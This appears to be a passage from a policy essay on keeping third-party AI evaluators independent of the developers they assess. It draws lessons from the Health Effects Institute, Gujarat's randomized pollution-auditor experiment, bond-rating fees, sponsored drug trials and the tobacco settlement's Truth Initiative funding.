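The trust gives members more protection when it has more money left. Members can ignore Meta's displeasure if the trust can cover five years of spending, but with only six months left, they have a reason to think about the next payment before publishing anything. A trust for AI evaluation could require a payment whenever its balance fell below three years of spending. If a company then refused to pay, evaluators would have about three years to publish and find another source of money.

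### Who controls each decision

The four bodies divide power in different ways:

| Body | Who appoints the decision-makers? | Who picks the questions? | Who reviews the work? | Who can stop the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | EPA and industry jointly agree on the board | Research Committee, after consulting sponsors | Separate Review Committee | EPA or companies, each for its own share |
| Italian fund | Public authorities | Italian Medicines Agency | Outside experts assess proposals | Parliament; the agency can delay calls |
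| PCORI | Mostly the head of the GAO | Board, after public comment | Outside peer reviewers | Congress |
| Oversight Board | Meta at first, then increasingly the board itself | Board, from appeals by users and Meta | Other board members | Meta, once the trust runs out |

HEI has the clearest division between choosing a study and judging it. PCORI is better protected from a sudden loss of funding, because its payers can't stop paying without a change in the law. The Oversight Board protects its individual members well, but its long-term income depends on the company whose decisions it reviews. A new fund could combine these features, since HEI's two committees would work just as well with a compulsory fee.

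The case for each design rests on individual examples and descriptions of the rules. The Six Cities reanalysis shows that a body that takes industry money can reach a conclusion the industry dislikes. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the same scientists would have done work as good with a government grant. The GAO's review mostly recorded the sponsors' opinions of HEI, and their satisfaction is doubtful evidence that HEI was independent.

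An AI fund could test whether a separate review committee reduces errors. It would send the committee a random selection of evaluation reports, let the original evaluators publish the rest after their usual checks, and then have a sample of tests from both groups repeated to compare error rates. Differences between whole institutions are harder to measure because there are so few institutions, and each has its own subject, staff and politics.

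### Rules for an AI evaluation board

Kalkar and colleagues would bar AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them from any role in governing the body that manages the fund. This is stricter than HEI's rule, which gives companies a say over board members. HEI's arrangement is tolerable because the EPA can refuse a candidate who is too friendly to industry. But where government and developers both want rapid growth, they might easily agree on somebody lenient. Letting an audit agency appoint the board, as with PCORI, would help. Fixed terms, and a rule that the payers can't remove members, would protect the board once it is appointed.

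Developers should still be able to suggest subjects, because they know about problems that outsiders have not noticed. Publishing their suggestions would make it easier to see whose priorities the board had followed. The board could also set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions it chooses without consulting developers. That money could fund work on subjects that every payer would prefer to avoid.

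Reviewers should come from outside the group that chose the study, and they should have access to its data. They should publish their criticism with the report, as HEI's reviewers do, so that readers can judge any disagreement. Money must already be available to repeat a study when its finding is important enough. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for this, with no veto for the companies that pay or the evaluators whose work is in question.

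HEI's handling of Harvard's records also suggests a way to deal with evidence that a developer will not publish, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment. A fund could appoint a second team to examine it in confidence and report whether it supports the first team's conclusions. Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed under heavy public pressure to hand over their data. A developer might refuse, so the law would have to give the second team a right of access.

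## Who assigns and pays the evaluator

The Health Effects Institute's expert panel chose the team that reanalysed the Six Cities data, so neither the EPA nor the vehicle makers could pick the analysts. AI proposals often leave that choice to the developer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two measures under which the developer would typically select and pay its own verifier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). A new Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court. The essay also says California's SB 813 failed this session, although Stan reported in September that the legislature had passed it.

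The best evidence on whether this choice matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors. The auditors measured emissions three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

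Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price factories paid, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the Board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

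1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
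4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), and averaging the results. As published, the formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor who understated one pollutant and overstated another could look accurate. An AI fund that paid for accuracy should count errors in both directions without letting them offset each other.

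### What changed in Gujarat

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and placed 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. This ruled out the possibility that the reported cluster was genuine, whether because plants had cleaned up just enough to pass or because the regulator had set the limit to suit them. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

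The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but around one reading in twenty was still falsely reported as compliant.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. In a stricter comparison, which measures each firm's readings against the back-checks, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

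About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate, from the journal article, depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent for air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the journal article doesn't give that percentage.

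The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant was slightly over it. Like the plants slightly over the limit, AI developers would have little reason to fix the faults an honest evaluator found if no regulator or customer acted on the report.

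Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for instance if auditors began to collude with the people who checked them.

### Why central payment remains untested

The plants under the new rules got all the changes at once, and their auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few plants per group for reliable results.

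Duflo and colleagues report what they call tentative evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at plants under the old rules also reported more accurately after a recent back-check, which suggests that checking works even where the plant hires the auditor.

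The Gujarat experiment gives no separate evidence about central payment, because central payment began at the same time and at the same plants as random assignment and back-checks. To isolate its effect, a researcher would have to assign all the auditors at random, set the same fee and back-check them equally often, but have half the plants pay their auditors directly. Advocates of a pooled fund for AI can cite the experiment in support of the whole package, but not as evidence that pooling the money would achieve anything by itself.

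### What an evaluator gains from leniency

A small example shows why the parts depend on each other. All the figures are invented. An AI evaluator has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. It expects future work from this developer to bring $500,000 in profit if the developer keeps it on. The chance of that is 90 per cent after a lenient report and 40 per cent after an honest one. If the developer chooses its evaluator, leniency is therefore worth

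(0.9 − 0.4) × $500,000 = $250,000

If a fund assigns evaluators at random, the report has no effect on future work, so this gain disappears.

Now suppose that the fund back-checks 20 per cent of evaluations, that a back-check reveals a hidden fault three times in four, and that being caught costs the evaluator $1 million in lost work and reputation. The expected penalty is

0.2 × 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $150,000

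If nobody would discover the omission in any other way, the evaluator's expected gain from leniency is:

| | Developer chooses the evaluator | Fund assigns at random |
|---|---|---|
| No back-checks | $250,000 | $0 |
| 20% back-checks | $100,000 | −$150,000 |

Back-checks alone don't make honesty more profitable than leniency, because the expected value of repeat business exceeds the expected penalty. Random assignment alone removes the reward for leniency but adds no penalty, so any favour from the developer, such as a consulting contract, could make leniency profitable. With both safeguards, the favour would have to be worth more than $150,000.

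Assignment alone also doesn't stop an evaluator from cutting corners. An evaluator that could save $60,000 by skipping the hardest tests would gain by skipping them unless somebody might check. Under the same assumptions, the fund would have to back-check at least 8 per cent of evaluations to make skipping those tests unprofitable.

The table leaves out who pays the fee because the fee in this example is fixed and certain. In practice, a developer that paid the evaluator directly could delay payment or dispute the bill, and paying from a pool would prevent this. But if developers could still choose their evaluators under the pool, then without back-checks leniency would still be worth $250,000.

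### Gujarat after the experiment

The Board adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the Board's officials nor the auditors can influence the match, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, reports that the revised scheme also has academic auditors recheck the work. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual circumstances, namely that factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed the old system was failing, and that the Board took part in the research from the start. The study also influenced guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

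Statewide adoption left no comparison group, so it was not a replication. The best available check, *Other important issues*, is less encouraging. This chapter of a 2022 report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national audit office, covers audits of 26 industrial units between 2017 and 2019. Only six of them calculated the plant's total emissions of air pollutants, and five of those got them wrong. Some readings did not match the Board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The Board had not asked auditors about the missing figures, and the public could not see the audit reports. About a fifth of the Board's posts were vacant.

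These units included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment, and readings can vary from day to day without anyone falsifying them. The findings therefore don't show that false reporting returned, but they suggest that random assignment is of limited use if the regulator lacks the staff to read auditors' reports.

India has since extended the idea to the whole country, with some gaps. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require auditors to be assigned at random. But another clause includes among an auditor's duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't mention a central pool or back-checks. They also treat any unauthorised disclosure of a company's information as misconduct. In March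 2026, the government chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme. The council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* said that application forms for prospective auditors would be available soon.

### Bond ratings after 1974

Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid at once. A change in the American bond market came closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970.

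Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, since both agencies should have raised a bond's rating if it had become safer. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, then rose until the difference disappeared. According to a summary by Jiang and colleagues, the average increase was about 20 per cent of a rating category, which reduced the interest a company paid by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

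This fits the view that agencies favour the people who pay them, but higher ratings can also be more accurate. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) studied the same switch and found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. Bonsall suggests that companies share more private information with an agency they hire.

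The two papers disagree mainly about what the rise in ratings means. Better information doesn't obviously explain why only the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest got higher ratings, though the issuers of those bonds may also have had the most to tell S&P. If Bonsall is right, cutting the financial tie between developers and AI evaluators could make evaluations less informed. A legal right of access could prevent that.

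The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, also defends payment by issuers. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities sensibly, but an agency can rank every security correctly and still make all of them look much too safe.

### The plan to assign rating agencies

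After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body choose which agency rated each new structured product, a security built from many loans, so that issuers could no longer shop around for the highest rating. Congress put a weaker version into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC had to study the idea and then create an assignment system, but only as it "determines is necessary or appropriate" (U.S. Code, 2010). According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC could also decline if it found an alternative that served investors better.

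The SEC's staff reported in December 2012. The law firm Orrick lists the three options they considered:

- an assignment system;
- changes to an existing programme that gives other agencies the data they need to publish ratings nobody has ordered;
- different ways of paying agencies, to reward accuracy.

The SEC staff did not choose between the options. They recommended more research before any decision, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). They also proposed a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

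The law made that outcome easy by setting a deadline for the study but not for the rule, and by giving the SEC two grounds for doing nothing. Legislators who want AI evaluators to be assigned could reverse the default, so that assignment begins on a fixed date unless the responsible agency publishes a better plan and has the authority to carry it out.

Assignment also has disadvantages. An agency guaranteed a share of the work has less reason to improve its methods, and a new agency can't win customers by being better. Investors might treat an officially assigned rating as officially approved. A random draw can send a complicated security to an agency that knows little about it. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest assigning financial auditors for more than one year.

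The objection about competition is weaker where companies don't choose evaluators mainly for quality. In Gujarat, auditors competed on price and leniency. But Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so competition had some value.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that merely ending payment by issuers would not make ratings more accurate. Agencies also need a reason to do good work, which the administrator could provide by sending more assignments to those with better records. This is slow with bonds, because a bad rating may go undetected for years, whereas the Gujarat researchers could measure an auditor's accuracy within a few weeks.

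### Industry-sponsored drug studies

Sponsors of drug research usually do more than pay for it, and may choose the question, design the trial and decide when to publish. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

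For side effects the evidence was too thin to say. The ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual quality checks, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment, so careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak rival, or with a good one at too low a dose. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. An AI evaluator could similarly run a sound test on an easy question, which is one more reason the developer should not set the questions.

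Some of the difference could also arise without bias, because manufacturers have good reason to pay for large trials only of products they already expect to work. The studies in the review were not randomly assigned to sponsors, so the review can't separate the effect of this selection from bias. It also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of control over the trial.

Even so, the review says more about bias than the gambling studies did, because it counted how often the results favoured the product.

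### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor may also lean towards a client without meaning to. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which students read the same information about a fictional company and acted as auditors for either its buyer or its seller. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, even in private estimates with a reward for coming close to the valuation of impartial experts.

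In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party. No money was at stake. In a real audit, auditors have more to lose from a wrong judgement, which might make them more careful, but they also have clients whom they know and want to keep.

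Changing the payer may only change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which investors paid for ratings. Participants' ratings still leaned towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the result. An AI evaluator funded by a developer's rivals, or by campaigners against AI, could lean towards finding faults.

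The Gujarat audits show that incentives can correct much bias, since the same firms reported differently under different rules. But many auditors there were probably inventing numbers, which they could simply stop doing. An AI evaluator more often has to judge whether an ambiguous result is alarming, which is closer to the accountants' task. A bonus for accuracy may not help someone who sincerely believes the lenient reading. A second evaluator who doesn't know the first one's conclusion would be more likely to correct that bias.

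### Assignment for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for checks on the quality of audits, and governments to create a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. These measures would provide something like back-checks, but without random assignment, auditors would still hope to be hired again.

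The fund could draw evaluators at random from those qualified in each subject, after removing any with a conflict of interest. A draw from all evaluators would work badly for AI, because a specialist in biological weapons can't necessarily test for cyberattacks. If a developer claimed that the chosen evaluator had a conflict, the fund would decide whether it did. Each assignment could run for a non-renewable three-year term, which would give the evaluator time to learn the developer's systems.

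The draw protects evaluators less when few are qualified. If only two could test a certain risk, a developer could offer consulting work to both before the draw. The fund could forbid evaluators from taking such work while they were eligible for the draw and for a year or two afterwards. It could also use part of the levy to train new specialists.

Back-checks are harder to copy for AI, because repeating a test doesn't always give the same result. The fund could start by reviewing failures that an evaluator should have caught. It could also have a second team hide known faults in a test version of a model, without telling the evaluator which assignments contain them, and count how many the evaluator finds. Developers would have to help build these versions, so the law would need to require their cooperation and bar them from telling the evaluator.

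## Tobacco settlement bodies, limits on speech and loss of funds

Random assignment and back-checks protect an evaluator's individual reports, but they do little for a research body whose funders set its purpose, or for one that suddenly loses its income. American tobacco companies have financed both kinds. From 1954 they ran their own research council, and after 1998 they had to fund an anti-smoking foundation they did not control.

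### Research that kept a question open

By late 1953, at least five published studies of patients and populations had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the biggest US tobacco companies responded in 1954 by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it. The companies would pay for research, promote the scientists who doubted the link, and make it look as if experts disagreed.

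Even an honest study of whether heredity affects cancer could help the cigarette companies by giving them another possible cause to talk about. They benefited as long as the public thought the causes of cancer were still unsettled, whereas the sponsor of a drug trial wants a particular answer.

Industry lawyers helped choose the Council's research, and a lawyer defending a company judges a study's usefulness differently from a scientist. In its lawsuit against the companies, the Justice Department (2003) argued that industry lawyers recommended and administered the Council's "special projects", and that the companies approved the recommendations. Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 judgment, published by vLex, covers these projects and witness preparation under the same heading, on research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers.

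The Council had never served the public, so "capture" is not quite the right word for it. An AI research body founded by developers could behave the same way. It might fund a series of careful, peer-reviewed papers on whether a model's false statements really count as deception, each ending with a call for more research. A fund could make this harder by stating in each call for proposals what earlier studies had established.

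A 1998 legal settlement required the tobacco companies to close the Council and two related organisations. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that the companies could revive the other two under stricter rules, but not the Council. Kessler's judgment went further and barred US companies from recreating the form or function of any of the three, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

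### A foundation that the companies could not run

In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states every year, without an end date, to settle the states' lawsuits. The states used part of their winnings to create the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, to discourage young people from smoking. The agreement, published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), set out three payments to it:

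| Payment | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Base payments, 1999–2008 | $25m a year | None; no reductions |
| Public education fund, 1999–2003 | $250m, then $300m a year | After the first year, adjusted for inflation and cigarette sales |
| Further education payments, from 2004 | $300m a year, with no end date | Only if the companies in the settlement held at least 99.05% of the market the year before |

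The companies had no seat on the foundation's board and no veto over its members. National associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two directors from their own ranks, and these six chose five experts in health or child psychology. The companies paid an escrow agent, which passed the money on, and could discuss the results with the directors at a conference every three years. These arrangements kept the companies further from the foundation than vehicle makers are from the Health Effects Institute, whose board members need the industry's agreement.

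The companies obtained limits on what the foundation could do and say. It could not lobby or take part in politics. It could spend the education fund only on messages about the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, and not on any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. The National Cancer Institute (2020) lists negotiated settlement restrictions among the industry's strategies for weakening anti-smoking campaigns.

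### What counts as vilification

The foundation launched its "truth" advertising campaign in February 2000. The advertisements targeted rebellious teenagers, the group most likely to start smoking. Published research suggested that the most effective way to deter them was to show how tobacco companies manipulated their customers. A ban on attacking companies therefore threatened the message most likely to work.

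Lorillard, then the fourth-largest US tobacco company, announced in January 2002 that it would sue the foundation. According to California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads*, the foundation went to court first and asked a Delaware judge to rule that Lorillard couldn't sue it because the foundation had not been a party to the settlement.

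In its 2006 decision, the Delaware Supreme Court described the disputed advertisements. In one, young people with megaphones stood outside a tobacco company's offices and offered it a giant shredder for its embarrassing documents. In another, a dog walker called Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, since cigarettes contain urea, a chemical also found in urine.

The judges ruled for the foundation. They defined vilification as denunciation that is unfounded as well as abusive or slanderous, and Lorillard did not dispute the facts in the advertisements. They also found no personal attack, largely because the young people sounded friendly and helpful.

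The foundation won, but the Supreme Court decided that an attack on the companies as a group could break the rule. A lower court had held that phrases such as "Big Tobacco" were too general to do so. The foundation was bound by the restrictions because the states had agreed to them when they created it, and the Supreme Court confirmed that Lorillard, one of the companies paying for the foundation, could sue it for breaking them.

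The foundation had also run a website that let visitors fill in the blanks of an angry email to tobacco company employees. The lower court found that some of these emails were personal attacks, but ordered no remedy. The foundation had removed the feature, and Lorillard had spent less than $1,000 to block the emails.

The court's definition of a personal attack would be dangerous in a law on AI evaluation because it depends partly on whether the speaker is "fiercely or severely critical". An evaluator would have to be that critical if a developer had hidden a serious fault. A rule against false statements of fact would protect developers without restricting evaluators' tone. Defamation law already provides such a rule, so a levy law may not need one.

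A dispute over speech can also delay funding. In March 2003, while the case was pending, Lorillard announced that it would put its next payment to the foundation into escrow, a decision Myers (2003) criticized in *By Withholding Funding from American Legacy Foundation Lorillard Shows Hypocrisy*. The payment was the last one the settlement guaranteed to the public education fund. An AI law should require developers to keep paying while they sue, as the EU required of the platforms that challenged their fees.

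### Philip Morris asks for the data

Philip Morris tried a quieter approach. In 2001, the foundation's researchers found that young people who had seen the company's own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", were more likely to say they might smoke. The foundation's president, Cheryl Healton, described what followed in the Justice Department's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton* (2005).

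Philip Morris brought a statistician to a meeting about the findings and then spent months asking for the raw data before the study appeared in a journal. The foundation answered many questions but withheld the data, because advisers warned that the company might use it to discredit the study before publication. It released the data publicly in May 2002, around when the article came out. A consultant to Philip Morris later found two misprints in the confidence intervals, which the foundation corrected. Healton said the company never shared its own data on whether its campaign worked.

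Healton was a witness against Philip Morris, so this is one side's account. A later analysis was also more favorable to the company. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* reports that remembering "Think. Don't Smoke" had almost no effect on young people's attitudes, while those who remembered the truth campaign well became more wary of smoking and of cigarette companies.

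The foundation's choice of timing seems right. Critics, including those with a financial interest, could check the study, but the company couldn't use early access to delay or undermine it. AI developers will want to see evaluators' data too, and they will sometimes find real mistakes. A fund could let them comment on factual errors within a fixed period and release the data to everyone on publication. It could also require developers to hand over any internal tests they cite in reply.

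### The 99.05 per cent condition

The foundation's largest source of income ended after the March 2003 payment. Its education fund would receive another $300 million in 2004 only if the companies in the settlement had kept at least 99.05 per cent of the US cigarette market in 2003. By early 2004 the four largest had between 92 and 93 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Campaign at Issue*. Discount manufacturers that started after the settlement held the rest. Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's attorney general, said, "We never anticipated that their market share would fall as it has."

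The settlement itself made such a fall likely. Companies that had signed it had to recover billions of dollars from their customers, while rivals that had not signed could charge less. The negotiators had seen this danger to the states' own income and written a formula for it. If the companies' combined market share fell, the states' payments would fall by

cut (in per cent) = 3 × [(share in 1997 − 2) − share last year]

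until the cut reached 50 per cent, after which it would grow more slowly. Suppose the companies had 99 per cent of the market in 1997 (an invented figure) and 93 per cent last year. The states would lose

3 × [(99 − 2) − 93] = 12 per cent

At the same market share, the foundation would lose its entire $300 million.

The states had other protections. The cut applied only if a firm of economists found that the settlement had contributed significantly to the loss of market share. A state could avoid it by passing and enforcing a law that removed the outsiders' cost advantage. If a court struck down a state's version of the model law, the state would usually still keep at least 35 per cent of its money, whereas the foundation's education payments had no such floor. North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, told state legislators that the companies would have to lose a tremendous amount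 of market share before the states' payments fell that far, according to minutes from the North Dakota Legislature (1999).

The foundation could lose its funding without anyone punishing it for its advertisements, because the companies only had to wait for their combined market share to fall below 99.05 per cent. Near that threshold they even had a reason to lose customers, since a drop to 99.04 per cent would save them $300 million a year.

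The foundation received about $309 million a year before the payments stopped. Afterwards it had the $25 million base payment and nearly $10 million a year from a separate settlement with makers of smokeless tobacco, a fall of almost 90 per cent. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) described it as in financial straits. Spending on the truth campaign had already fallen from $112.7 million in the 2001 financial year to $58.9 million in 2004. Healton thought an effective national campaign would cost $100 million to $150 million a year.

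The foundation survived because it had expected trouble. Its board had invested a third of the settlement payments, and its assets had reached $743.3 million, according to Youth Today. But an endowment has to be very large to replace an annual income. If the foundation could safely spend 4 per cent of its assets a year, it would have about $30 million to spend. At that rate, a campaign costing $100 million a year would need an endowment of $2.5 billion.

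With the board's approval, Healton, the foundation's president, asked Philip Morris to continue the education payments under a new binding agreement. The company had not agreed by 2005. The settlement had protected the foundation from having to please the companies, but because it lost income, it asked one of them for money. The foundation also couldn't campaign for a change in the law, because it was not allowed to lobby, as Healton said, "even for its own survival". A law on AI evaluation could restrict the fund's political campaigning but should let it tell legislators what it needs.

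An AI levy could fail in a similar way if it applied only to companies that signed an agreement, because new developers could take customers from the signatories without paying anything. Charging every developer above a certain size would avoid this. Any reduction in the levy when revenue falls should be gradual. Anti-smoking funding can reasonably fall as people smoke less, but a fall in developers' revenue would not make the models already in use any safer.

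### How much did the campaign reduce smoking?

The loss of funds mattered more if the advertisements worked. The best-known evidence that they did is a 2005 study by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues, which CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, describes. The researchers compared a yearly survey of about 50,000 American school pupils, aged roughly 13 to 18, with the amount of "truth" advertising shown in each of 210 television markets.

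The advertising was national, but young people saw much more of it in some areas than in others. If the campaign worked, smoking should have fallen faster where they saw more. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for differences between pupils, local income and education, cigarette prices, and each state's spending on tobacco control.

Smoking among pupils fell by 3.2 per cent a year before the campaign and by 6.8 per cent a year afterwards. By 2002, 18.0 per cent of pupils smoked. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 19.6 per cent without the campaign. By that estimate, the advertisements accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall since 1999, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. Not counting staff and evaluation, the foundation spent about $294 million on the campaign in its 2000 to 2002 financial years, which is nearly $1,000 for each young person kept from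 smoking.

The study was observational. Areas that saw fewer advertisements tended to be more rural, poorer and less educated, and smoking there might have fallen more slowly anyway for reasons the adjustments missed. Pupils also reported their own smoking, and those who had seen many advertisements may have been more reluctant to admit to it. The timing supports the result, however, because the researchers found little effect in 2000, a few months after the launch, and a clear one in 2001. If the areas with more advertising had been different all along, a gap should have appeared straight away.

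The foundation was also measuring its own success. Healton and another foundation executive were two of the five authors, and a contractor paid by the foundation analysed the data. The foundation was about to lose most of its income, so it had a strong interest in showing that its work saved lives. The study calls for the same caution as the industry-funded studies of bias in gambling research.

Other studies had mixed results. Farrelly and other colleagues followed a different group of young people up to 2004 and estimated that the campaign had kept about 456,000 of them from starting to smoke. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign*, studied Florida, which had run the original truth campaign and then ended it. Smoking kept falling at first, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 and over.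 Without a comparison state, they could not show that ending the campaign was the cause. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* found no evidence that seeing the advertisements in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by age 19 or 20. The campaign probably reduced teenage smoking in its early years, though perhaps by less than the foundation estimated, and some of the effect may have faded.

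### Settlement money in state budgets

The states received far more than the foundation did, and the settlement did not require them to spend it on tobacco. In the 2026 financial year they will collect about $7 billion in settlement payments and $14.7 billion in tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They will spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit. That is 3.4 per cent of the combined revenue, or about a tenth of the settlement money alone.

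The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* compares this with the $3.3 billion that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine meets the recommended level. Tobacco companies spend nearly 12 times as much on marketing as the states spend on prevention. Truth Initiative, which helped publish these comparisons, and its partners want states to spend more, but the shares come from simple arithmetic.

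State spending on tobacco prevention rose to $749.7 million in 2002, fell to $456.7 million in 2012 and then rose again, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Even before adjusting for inflation, states are spending less than they did 24 years ago.

Kentucky puts half of its settlement money into helping farms diversify and divides the rest between early childhood and health care funds. LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* reports that none goes specifically to tobacco prevention. These are respectable ways to spend public money, and helping tobacco farmers grow something else may even reduce their dependence on smokers, but a prevention programme has to compete with every other good cause in the budget.

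In 2002 Washington State sold part of its future tobacco settlement payments. Its Tobacco Settlement Authority (2002) issued bonds to buy the first $30 million the state was due to receive and 29.2 per cent of the payments from July 2003. The state got money at once, and investors took the risk that cigarette sales would fall. But the state could no longer use the share it sold to fund prevention.

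States also gained a financial interest in the tobacco companies' success, because the payments states receive shrink when the companies sell fewer cigarettes or lose business to manufacturers outside the settlement. The British Treasury has a similar interest in online gambling.

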